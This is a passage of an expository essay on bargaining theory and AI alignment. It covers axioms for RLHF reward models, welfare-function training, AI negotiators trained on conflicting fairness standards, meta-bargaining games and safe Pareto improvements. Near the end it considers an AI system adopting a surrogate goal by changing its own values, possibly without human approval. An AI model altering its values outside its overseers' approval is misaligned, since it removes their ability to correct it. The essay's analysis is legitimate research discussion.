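The tests used 25,000 artificial negotiations and two datasets of negotiations between people. In CaSiNo, people bargained over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, people divided books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other person valued them. The table gives the average Nash product as a percentage of the paper's benchmark.

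| Method | Artificial | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24% | 6% | 67% |
| One correction at the end | 51% | 6% | 66% |
| Guidance at every step | 59% | 46% | 88% |
| Guidance only in the last steps | 99% | 54% | 89% |

Correcting the finished result hardly helps on the human data, because the model has already produced the kind of poor bargain that people tend to make. Guiding the model at every step works better, but the early estimates are mostly noise, and adjusting them interferes with what the model has learned.

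The percentage scores on human data seem to measure closeness to a single point, about (0.71, 0.71), rather than to the best division of the actual food, water and firewood. The guidance assumes that the frontier is a quarter circle with a radius of 1. The guided model's results imply a benchmark product of 0.5 for both human datasets, which is the largest product on that quarter circle when both fallbacks are zero. On such a frontier, an ordinary solver could find Nash's solution directly from the fallbacks.

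The method also needs the correct fallbacks and priorities from the start, and the paper acknowledges that these may be unavailable when the parties are adversaries. If Ben lies about his fallback, the system will still steer accurately, but towards the wrong solution.

### What ordinary training on human feedback does

Most developers of language models don't ask for utilities at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score r so that the scores fit these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

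e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that this treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. When people do want different things, the formula combines their preferences, so one can judge it by axioms, as one would a voting method or a bargaining rule. They test it against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers a to b, then a gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible reward function would rank every pair of responses as the majority does, then the learned scores produce that ranking.

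Their main theorem is that the Bradley–Terry model breaks both axioms when the score has to be a weighted sum of a response's features. So does every other method in a broad class that penalises disagreement with people's choices.

A version of their example with invented labels shows how this happens. Suppose the features are detail and accuracy, and three responses have levels of (3, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1). Two thirds of the raters value both features equally, so they rank the responses in that order. The others want less detail and don't care about accuracy, so they rank them in reverse. The scores that best fit these choices are evenly spaced, and so are the levels of detail, but not the levels of accuracy. The reward model therefore puts all its weight on detail.

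Suppose we add a near copy of each response, and the copy of the third has levels of (0.99, 1.02), making it slightly less detailed and slightly more accurate. Every rater prefers this copy to the original, but the reward model scores it lower because it has less detail. The raters' unanimous preference barely affects training because the two responses are so similar that any reasonable set of weights fits that preference about equally well.

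Ge and colleagues designed another rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that some weighted sum could produce and that respect unanimous preferences. Among these, it chooses the one that places the responses that beat the most others in majority votes as high as possible.

Ge and colleagues note that the failure of Pareto optimality disappears if the reward model can give each response any score, in which case the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the Borda count. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that making the model somewhat more flexible isn't enough, with counterexamples for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. They explain that training uses a limited model's capacity mostly to fit common comparisons and responses that differ a lot.

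This suggests changing the comparisons instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and are the same size, though majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are much less regular, but developers could choose or reweight them to come closer to this condition.

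These counterexamples prove that violations are possible but don't show how often they occur. Unanimity also becomes rare as the number of raters grows, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. In that case, a model might learn to prefer a response that is worse by every principle.

For compromise, the link with the Borda count is more important. In the assisted dying example, the Borda count picks the majority's favourite, policy A, over the compromise, policy C. Training on pooled comparisons would also rank A above C.

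Theorists have also compared RLHF with the utilitarian standard. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), ordinary training guarantees only that the effects on total welfare of small changes in each data source's weight average to zero. If the weights maximized total welfare, each of these effects would be zero. Otherwise, developers could raise total welfare by giving some sources more weight. Oko and colleagues are less critical, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of a 2026 conference paper cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

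### Training on an explicit welfare function

Developers can also learn a separate reward for each group and then state how to combine them. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues did this in 2024 by learning each party's rewards from recorded comparisons and then optimising a single policy for the Nash product, the sum, or an egalitarian standard. A related method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

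Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses Nash's idea of equilibrium rather than his bargaining solution. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) explains that the method treats training as a contest between two policies, won by the one whose response more people prefer. At equilibrium, a policy wins at least half the time against any other. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that this is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1980s.

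The assisted dying example shows how much these standards can differ. Group 1, with 60 per cent of the people, scores policies A, B and C at 10, 0 and 8, and group 2 scores them at 0, 100 and 80. A language model can vary its answers at random, so lotteries between the policies are possible.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons with unrestricted scores | A ranked first |
| Nash learning from human feedback | always A |
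| Largest sum, weighted by group size | always B |
| Best result for the worst-served group | A 88% of the time, C 12% |
| Largest Nash product, weighted by group size | always C |

The standard that protects the worst-served group gives group 2 its least favourite policy 88 per cent of the time. Group 2's scores run up to 100, so a 12 per cent chance of C is enough to match group 1's expected score. The standard makes sense only if the two groups' scales are comparable.

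Learned rewards make this problem worse. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks her favoured response 73 per cent of the time appears to find it one unit better than the alternative, and a person who picks it 95 per cent of the time, almost three units better. But the second person may just be a more careful rater. Summing the rewards would then give careful raters more influence, while a max-min standard would give them less.

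Multiplying all of one group's gains by three doesn't change the Nash solution, which is a good reason to prefer it for learned rewards. But developers still have to choose a fallback for each group, perhaps the model's behaviour before this stage of training. Also, the rewards measure how consistently people choose between responses, while utilities in Nash's theory measure what risks they would take.

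Research on these methods is still at an early stage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the connections between language-model training and social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice". It also warns that pooling the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors already applies an unstated rule for combining preferences. Separate rewards would make that rule explicit, but the contractors would still be unrepresentative.

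### From single answers to whole futures

Bargaining over the whole future would require much more than any of these systems can do. The diffusion model handles two parties with three numbers each, and Gupta and colleagues tested their mediator with ten. A rater can read two answers about assisted dying and pick one, but nobody can read two complete futures. People would have to compare summaries, and whoever wrote them could influence the result.

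Someone also has to think of the options. If a language model generates them and never proposes a particular policy, no welfare function can select that policy. When the options are whole futures, the feasible set depends on technologies and institutions that don't exist yet. Leaving out a good compromise could matter more than the choice between Nash's rule and another.

The problem of small worlds also applies here. Maximizing a separate Nash product for every prompt rules out trades between questions, but a single bargain that covers more questions requires the system to know more about everyone at the start.

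Developers can at least correct mistakes in language models. If they find that they have misjudged a group's views on medical questions, they can collect new comparisons and retrain the model. In Kosoy's mathematical ideal, the bargain settles the outcome permanently, so a group whose utilities the system had misjudged could not get the result changed.

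## When people disagree about which solution is fair

A stated rule settles the dispute over computing time only if Ana and Ben both accept it. Ana does best under the utilitarian rule, followed in order by the Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian rules, and Ben ranks the four in the opposite order. A critic can therefore object that choosing a rule amounts to the same bargain over computing time.

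Using a bargaining rule to choose among the rules doesn't help settle the disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben bargain over which of the four rules to use, and may also draw lots between them. The efficient outcomes again run from (4, 4) to (12, 0). Nash's rule still picks (6, 3), Kalai–Smorodinsky still picks (7.2, 2.4), and the other two also pick the same outcomes as before. Anyone who favoured a rule at the start therefore has the same reason to favour it for choosing among the rules.

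The objection doesn't show that all rules are equally good. Ana may like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it gives her more, but her motive doesn't weaken the argument from monotonicity, which Ben can assess. The practical problem remains, because people who never settle on a rule may end up with no agreement.

### Agents trained on different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. Normative disagreement arises when the companies train their systems on different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both sides.

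Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get (4, 1). If both choose Stravinsky, they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach has the largest sum of payoffs, Stravinsky is best by the egalitarian standard, and a fair coin toss between the two, worth (3, 1.5), has the largest product. With symmetric payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss is best by every impartial standard, so the disagreement disappears. Impartiality also rules out some efficient outcomes in asymmetric games. For example, no impartial standard ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10).

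In another game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. They can pick up some coins only by moving onto them together, and one player benefits more from these shared coins. Each player can take certain other coins alone. The players get the largest total by always taking the shared coins, but under a standard that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less from them may take some of the other coins without retaliation. For comparison, the study included a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each with one obvious way to cooperate.

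The agents learned by two methods. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, adjusts an agent's policy to account for how the other agent will learn in response. It uses no stated welfare function. The second trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and the agent switches to the punishing policy when it detects cheating. Stastny and colleagues used this method with two welfare functions, the sum of the players' rewards and that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

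They then paired agents that had trained separately. They scored each pair by whichever welfare function gave its result the highest score, from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best possible result. In the comparison games, the agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. In one set of pairings in the coin game, two agents trained on the sum scored 0.82 together, but an agent trained on the sum and one trained to avoid inequality scored 0.12. Some agents also mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it, which made the results worse.

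The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of several acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only real cheating. In the same set of pairings, a partner that accepted either standard raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

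However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Ana's system accepts either the Kalai–Smorodinsky or the egalitarian rule and Ben's accepts only the egalitarian, they will settle at (4, 4). Each owner therefore has a reason to send an inflexible agent, and two inflexible agents will clash. Stastny and colleagues also prove that if each agent follows an equilibrium policy for the standard that favours its own side, neither can get more than the other's standard would have given it. Ana would then get at most 4 and Ben at most 2.4.

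These agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards exactly, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The study suggested that future agents might discuss the axioms and agree on a rule themselves. Language models can now hold such a discussion, but they may not reach agreement. Later theoretical work has looked for ways to reduce the losses while the disagreement lasts.

### A game of choosing rules

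The economist Eric van Damme tried to stop the regress in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). In his game, each party names a bargaining solution and demands what that solution would give them. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives someone more than they demanded. They then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes and repeat the process.

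Suppose Ana names Kalai–Smorodinsky and Ben names Nash. She demands 7.2 and he demands 3, which together would take 13.2 hours a day. They discard every outcome that gives either of them more than they demanded, so their demands become the most they can get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on these maxima, so it moves to about (6.55, 2.73), and Ana now demands 6.55. Removing other outcomes doesn't change Nash's solution, so Ben still demands 3. In the next round Ana's demand falls to about 6.26, and it keeps falling towards 6. She ends up with what she would have got by naming Nash's solution. If both had named Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ben could have raised his utility from 2.4 to 3 by switching to Nash.

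Van Damme proved that if the parties must name solutions that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and sensitive to risk, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Risk sensitivity means that a party never loses when the other becomes more averse to risk, which an arbitrator might reject as unfair to cautious people. Ben can't name his favourite, the egalitarian rule, because it violates scale invariance. If he could, he would demand 4, Ana would demand 6 under Nash's rule, and the game would stall. Both rules satisfy independence, so discarding outcomes above those demands would change neither demand.

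A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also object that a game in which players discard outcomes is biased towards solutions that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, such as Nash's.

Economists have since modified the game, and different versions support different solutions. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's original can produce inefficient results and fixed this without changing his conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed a game that allows every bargaining solution and any number of parties and also supports Nash. But Chun (1988) modified van Damme's game so that only Kalai–Smorodinsky is optimal in the same sense, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) gets that result from a version with fewer defects. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*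 changes Chun's game further, making the egalitarian solution the only equilibrium in every problem. Ana would want to play Chun's game and Ben would want the egalitarian version, so they would have to bargain over which game to play.

Other procedures produce a compromise between the rules instead of choosing one. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, obtain Nash's solution as a compromise between two egalitarian standards. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, propose a procedure that repeatedly improves the disagreement point until it reaches the efficient frontier.

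One way to do this for Ana and Ben is to guarantee each of them the lower of the two amounts proposed for them, then bargain again from there. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives (7.2, 2.4) and the egalitarian rule gives (4, 4), so the new fallback is (4, 2.4). From that fallback the rules give (5.6, 3.2) and about (5.07, 3.47), which are much closer together. Further rounds lead to (5.28, 3.36). Both owners might find this reasonable, but Ana could do better by naming the utilitarian rule. She would then demand the whole day in every round, so Ben's guarantee would stay at zero while hers rose until she had all twelve hours. This procedure therefore also requires prior agreement on which rules are acceptable.

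### Settling on a rule early

People may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it favours. Suppose Ana and Ben choose between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky when they buy the system, and each is equally likely to be the one who runs out of work after eight hours. Nash's rule will give each of them six hours. Kalai–Smorodinsky will give 7.2 hours to the owner with plenty of work and 4.8 to the other. Each owner can therefore expect an average of six hours under either rule, so they can choose on other grounds. Real parties usually know more about their future needs. A company with many uses for a shared system can expect to do well under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and would probably argue for it.

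Developers who train systems separately also need a rule that each can expect the others to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Treutlein argues that plausible axioms can make a bargaining solution a Schelling point, and that Nash's solution could be one. The argument concerns agents who can't communicate, so it applies better to secretive rivals than to a public that can debate the rule. The experiments in which people preferred the largest product give Nash's solution some further support.

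*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) considers societies in which people can impose outcomes that break the prevailing norm, but at a cost to themselves. The norm that is easiest to sustain depends on the technology available for imposing outcomes, and may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal division of money or something else. A rule that is stable among today's institutions might therefore not be stable among AI systems with different means of coercion.

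An early choice could also make a mistake permanent. Developers can reduce that risk by committing to less. One option DiGiovanni mentions is to put strong norms of impartiality or symmetry into a model specification, a document describing how an AI system should behave, and let outsiders audit it. This would exclude the most one-sided demands but leave open the choice among Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian rule.

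### Leaving the choice to more capable AI

Another option is to let more capable AI systems choose the rule. They may understand bargaining better than any economist, and they will have more information about the available options. Waiting for these systems also lets people hear better arguments before committing to a rule.

But rival systems won't necessarily reach the same answer as they become more capable. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different beliefs or reason differently with limited computing power. Being good at other tasks also doesn't guarantee being good at avoiding failed negotiations.

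Two such systems could lock in incompatible demands, as in DiGiovanni's model. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, adds that this can happen by accident if each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the promise would give the other a reason to demand more.

It is hard to say how a single shared system should choose. If it chooses the rule it predicts Ana and Ben would adopt, it is carrying out a predicted bargain. If it relies on its own judgement of fairness, that judgement comes at least partly from training, and developers influence it through the data they use even if they give the matter no thought. Letting the system choose makes most sense when its owners can see its reasons and reject its choice.

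### Safe Pareto improvements

Parties who can't agree on a rule can still agree to make failure less harmful. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two states that would otherwise fight over a territory might hold a lottery for it, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

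Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to insist on their preferred rule or give way. If both give way, they use Nash's solution. If both insist, they delete each other's files, which leaves them at (−5, −2.5).

| | Ben insists on egalitarian | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ana insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky | (−5, −2.5) | (7.2, 2.4) |
| Ana gives way | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |

Suppose they promise beforehand that if both insist, neither will delete anything, and the system will work four hours a day for Ana and 4.8 for Ben. The top left entry becomes (4, 2.4) and the others stay the same. If both then behave as they would have without the promise, neither can end up worse off, and both gain whenever they would have clashed, even though they still disagree about which rule is fair.

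It is essential that they behave as before. In the original game, Ana gains 1.2 by insisting if Ben gives way but loses 9 if he also insists. After the change, neither of them ever loses by insisting. If they took advantage of this, both would always insist and end up at (4, 2.4), even when they would otherwise have settled at (6, 3). The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects parties to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. That condition still has no settled definition. One candidate is that a party's demands must not depend on whether the other takes part, and another is that they must not depend on whether it expects the other to take part.

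*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) examines when self-interested agents would adopt such arrangements on their own. Each agent chooses a program that can read the other's program. If the programs would otherwise reach a bad outcome, each lists the improvements it would accept, and they carry out an efficient choice from those on both lists. An agent can add outcomes to its list that are good for itself but give the other agent no more than the lowest payoff that other agent could get from any efficient outcome. These additions give the other agent no new reason to hold out. When both agents make them, each is sure to get at least the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome.

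The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The agents know each other's utilities and possible strategies.
- They commit independently and at the same time.
- Everyone knows that the commitments are binding, for instance because the agents can read each other's source code.
- Their beliefs meet some mild requirements. Roughly, each expects the other to respond to a program that offers to renegotiate just as it would to the same program without the offer.

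The researchers expect the first condition to be easy to relax. DiGiovanni's later model of AI bargaining drops the assumption of simultaneous commitment, because real systems might commit in stages while learning about each other.

If the efficient outcomes in dispute run only from (4, 4) to (7.2, 2.4), the guarantee for Ana and Ben is (4, 2.4). If Ana may also demand the whole day, Ben's worst efficient payoff is zero and the guarantee falls to (4, 0). Ruling out the most extreme standards therefore protects Ben even if he and Ana never agree on a single rule. At (4, 2.4), the system is still idle for 3.2 hours a day. Ana and Ben could share those hours, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will agree on how.

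Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal. Ana's AI system could start treating a worthless file as important, so that Ben gets the same concessions by threatening that file instead of her real work. If he carries out the threat, she loses almost nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. It also warns that developers could accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting one, for example by forbidding it to change its values without human approval and then leaving it unable to reach a human.

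Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and the parties may prefer different ones. The 2024 result only partly solves this problem. Oesterheld has also pointed out that a safe Pareto improvement may be better than the parties' default strategies without being better than every other alternative. Even a perfect one would not be an alignment target, because it limits the harm when separate parties or their systems clash, while the builders of a shared system still have to choose what it does in ordinary use.

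### The same objection to predicted outcomes

Builders can't settle the dispute by forecasting a bargain, because the forecast depends on the bargaining procedure and people can disagree about that too. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) analyse a procedure in which two players can revise their claims or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The procedure leads to Nash's solution if it allows no revisions and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if it allows all revisions. Once Ana and Ben know that the system will carry out their predicted bargain, Ana has a reason to say that they would revise their claims and Ben has a reason to deny it.

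If the parties have an established way of bargaining, records of their past bargains can settle a dispute about which procedure to assume. Disagreement is therefore a weaker objection to using predicted outcomes than to using normative solutions. But millions of strangers have no such records, and each group could favour the procedure that benefits it.

If builders chose a rule by forecasting which one the parties would adopt, as a defender of prediction might suggest, Ana's patience would influence the choice. It influences a predicted division of the hours in the same way. Builders can keep her patience from affecting the choice of rule by judging her argument for monotonicity on its merits.
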